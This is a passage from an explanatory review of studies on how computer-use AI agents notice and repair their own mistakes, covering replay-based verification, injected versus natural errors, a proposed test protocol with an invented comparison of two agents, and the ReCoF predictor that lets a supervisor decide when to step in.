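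Comparisons between different distances from the mistake also need caution. When the starting point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the mistake, GPT-5.5 recognised more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but passed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences had become more visible while the screenshot of the original mistake had dropped out of the agent's 20-screenshot memory. That may be right, but the two groups of states also differ, because fewer runs were long enough to provide a state at 25 steps. Some results may also rest on very few cases. Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 7.7% to 0.0% between the same two points could reflect one success in 13 cases followed by none.

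Hu and colleagues also tested whether practice helps by training one copy of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on recoveries from flawed states and another on a similar amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. Recovery training raised the share of errors the model recognised from 19.9% to 35.2%, while training on successful runs raised it only to 23.6%. This is good evidence that recovery training did more than make the model familiar with the tasks. Complete recovery remained rare, however. The model's chance of passing at least once in three attempts rose from 1.2% to 4.7% immediately after the mistake, and stayed at zero 20 or more steps after it.

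### Checking a repair by replay

An agent can restore what is visible on the screen and leave something else broken. For example, it might close a settings window it opened by mistake without undoing a setting it changed there. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by replaying actions that are known to work.

Their procedure has four steps.

1. Record a run in which the agent succeeds, then replay its actions several times and keep the run only if every replay succeeds.
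2. Return to an intermediate point and make the agent drift into an erroneous state.
3. Let the agent try to restore the earlier state.
4. Replay the remaining actions of the successful run and see whether they still complete the task.

If the replay fails, the restored state differs from the original in a way that matters. Bang and colleagues also require the visible state to match. This combined check agreed with human judgement better than replay alone in 82.0% of comparisons, better than a check without replay in 63.0%, and better than GPT-5.4 as a judge in 54.0%. The margin over GPT-5.4 is small, so a model judge may be an adequate substitute where replay is impractical.

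The agents rarely restored the earlier state when they continued from the error. When Bang and colleagues gave a model the target state and asked it to return there, recovery success rose more than tenfold. The models evidently had some ability to undo mistakes but rarely used it unprompted. But the request also revealed that something was wrong and what the correct state looked like, so the models didn't have to notice or diagnose the error.

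Restoring the exact earlier state is a stricter requirement than repairing a mistake. An agent that saves a file in the wrong folder can move the file to the right one and carry on. The task may then succeed even though the folder windows look different and a replay of fixed mouse clicks could fail. Replay works well for testing whether an agent can undo a mistake, but letting the agent finish in its own way and examining the result is a better test of whether it has repaired one.

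Bang and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect undo would help. They took desktop tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed, used a model to locate the error in each failed run, and restarted the agent from various earlier points. Restarting partway through the run, including one step before the error, led to more successes than starting over. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew.

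### Whether injected errors resemble an agent's own

Hu and colleagues found that errors in planning and perception, such as choosing records from the wrong year or misreading a quantity, caused 57.3% of the failures in their test. Ending the task wrongly caused another 23.5%, and faulty execution only 19.1%. But they estimate that execution errors make up 71.2% of the root causes in GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors, each corrected immediately. An agent could be good at recovering from a misplaced click and still not notice that it has been using last year's figures.

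CUA-Recovery's sample leans toward harder mistakes, because every mistake in it came from a failed run. The quick repairs that were common in ReInBench would never appear in it. The mistakes an agent makes in ordinary use probably include many more easy ones than CUA-Recovery and more hidden ones than GUI-Reflection. GUI-RobustEval, a benchmark by Bu and colleagues, also uses agents' own mistakes, but on shorter tasks.

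Planting the same types of error that agents make themselves solves only part of the problem. An agent that mistakenly chooses last year's records has misunderstood something, and its reasoning before and after the choice reflects that misunderstanding. If an evaluator swaps the records in an otherwise correct run, the agent's earlier reasoning still refers to the right year. This contradiction may make the planted error easier to spot, but it could also make the error harder to repair if the agent trusts its earlier reasoning and assumes the records must be right.

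Injected errors are still the best way to compare agents, because every agent gets the same mistake. They also let an evaluator vary the error's severity or delay while keeping the task fixed. An agent's own mistakes are better for estimating how it will behave in use. Where possible, an evaluator should measure how often the agent repairs injected errors and its own errors of the same type. If it repairs 60% of injected wrong-file errors but only 25% of its own, the injected errors are too easy, and the test overstates how often the agent will recover in use.

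### A test protocol

A full test needs an environment that the evaluator can save and restore. Otherwise, the evaluator can rebuild a state by replaying the recorded actions, but only if the environment responds the same way each time.

**The test should use natural mistakes from both passing and failing runs**, so that it includes mistakes the agent can repair and mistakes it can't. These should be identified with the same labelling rule used to count mistakes, so that the results apply to the mistakes counted. To compare agents, the test should pool mistakes from all of them and start every agent from the same states.

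Testers can grade the severity of each mistake by leaving it in place and replaying the rest of a correct solution, skipping any steps that would repair it. If the task still passes and the final state is acceptable, the mistake was harmless. For other mistakes, testers should record whether an agent can undo the mistake and how many steps the shortest repair takes. A state that no agent could repair can test whether an agent stops and reports the problem, but it shouldn't count toward the repair rate.

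**Testers can restart the agent several times from just before the mistake and several times from just after it.** The restarts from before the mistake measure how hard the remaining task is without it. Every restart should allow the same number of further steps and give the agent no warning. If the agent passes 70% of the time from before the mistake and 56% from after it, the mistake lowers the pass rate by 14 percentage points.

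Both more states and more restarts per state reduce the uncertainty, but more states usually help more. If m is the number of states and n the number of restarts from each, the standard error of the average pass rate is

√((B + W / n) / m),

where B is the variance in the true pass rate between states and W is the average variance between restarts from the same state. Suppose an agent passes 90% of the time from half of the states and 10% from the rest, so that B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. With 500 runs in total, 50 states with 10 restarts each give a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. Using 100 states with five restarts each reduces it to 4.2 points. Five restarts are still enough to distinguish most states that the agent handles reliably from those where it needs luck.

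Testers should **vary the error signal** by running the restarts with the normal message, with a vague one such as "operation failed", and with no message. The environment must stay believable, so to hide a failed test, they should remove the test itself. Otherwise the agent could run it and get a result that contradicts what it was shown. In a further condition, testers should tell the agent which step was wrong. An agent that recovers only when told has trouble noticing the mistake, and one that fails even then has trouble repairing it. Testers should switch off the scaffold's automatic retries and rollback in a separate condition, because changing them along with the message would leave two possible causes for any difference.

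**Verifying the repaired state.** Pysklo and colleagues compare every record in the environment before and after the run. A task fails if any change is neither required nor on a short list of exceptions, such as timestamps. This catches an agent that fixes one calendar event but deletes another. For code, evaluators should run extra tests that the agent can't see, including one aimed at the original mistake.

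### An example with equal pass rates

The figures below are invented. Agents P and Q each pass 60% of their ordinary runs. The evaluator collects 50 consequential mistakes from each agent and restarts both agents five times from every state in each condition.

| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs that pass | 60% | 60% |
| Pass from just before the mistake | 70% | 70% |
| Pass after the mistake, normal error signal | 56% | 54% |
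| Pass after the mistake, no error signal | 49% | 14% |
| Pass with a verified repair, no error signal | 47% | 5% |
| Pass after the mistake, no error signal, but told which step was wrong | 55% | 52% |

The two agents have almost the same pass rate when they receive normal error signals. Without those signals, Agent P's pass rate falls by 7 percentage points and Agent Q's falls by 40. Most of Agent Q's remaining passes aren't recoveries, because in 9 of every 14 the mistake is still in the result and the outcome check misses it.

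Agent Q can repair most of these mistakes once it knows about them, so its main weakness is failing to notice them. A developer could add tests or make the agent check its work before finishing. Teaching it more ways to undo a mistake would help much less.

This difference did not show in the ordinary pass rate because most mistakes on the usual tasks produce a signal. On tasks where half of the mistakes produced no signal, Agent P would pass about 52.5% of the time after a mistake, the average of 56% and 49%, while Agent Q would pass about 34%. The 35-point difference between the agents without a signal is far larger than the likely sampling error, but the 2-point difference with a signal could easily be chance.

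### Predicting a repair when the error occurs

A supervisor watching a live run can't restart it five times. Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict, at the step where an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. ReCoF receives the goal and up to five recent steps, including any screenshots. It combines a language model's assessment of the error with classifiers trained on earlier errors and their outcomes, and accounts for which model the agent uses.

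Duan and colleagues report macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for repaired and unrepaired errors so that both count equally. ReCoF scored between 73.0% and 74.2% on 238 errors that it hadn't seen in training. The table compares ReCoF with simply asking the same language model for a prediction. The number of errors for each agent can be worked out from the reported percentages.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kimi K2.5 |
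|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test | 120 | 63 | 55 |
| Of those, never repaired | 53 | 23 | 18 |
| Macro-F1, asking the model | 68.8% | 72.9% | 61.7% |
| Macro-F1, ReCoF | 73.5% | 74.2% | 73.0% |
| Unrepaired errors that ReCoF flagged | 74.7% | 64.4% | 58.9% |
| ReCoF's flags that were correct | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

ReCoF's predictions are useful but far from dependable. About three in ten of its flags would interrupt an agent that was going to repair the error itself, and it misses between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors that agents never repair. For Sonnet 4.5, its advantage is finding about two more of the 23 unrepaired errors.

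These results probably overstate how well ReCoF would perform in a live system. ReCoF starts from a step that annotators have already identified as an error, whereas a live monitor would first have to find that step. ReCoF's language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, also helped draft the labels. People checked the labels, but any model bias left in them could make ReCoF's predictions look more accurate than they are.

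A supervisor also shouldn't treat every error alike. If p is the chance that the agent won't repair the error, L the loss if it doesn't, and C the cost of stepping in, then intervening makes sense when

p × L > C,

assuming that the intervention works. With a review that costs $2 and a possible loss of $20, the supervisor should step in whenever p is above 10%. With a possible loss of $3, it is better to wait unless p is above 67%. ReCoF's thresholds aim for balanced accuracy, so they would need adjusting for either case. Duan and colleagues didn't carry out any interventions, so it is still unknown whether acting on these predictions would help agents complete more tasks.
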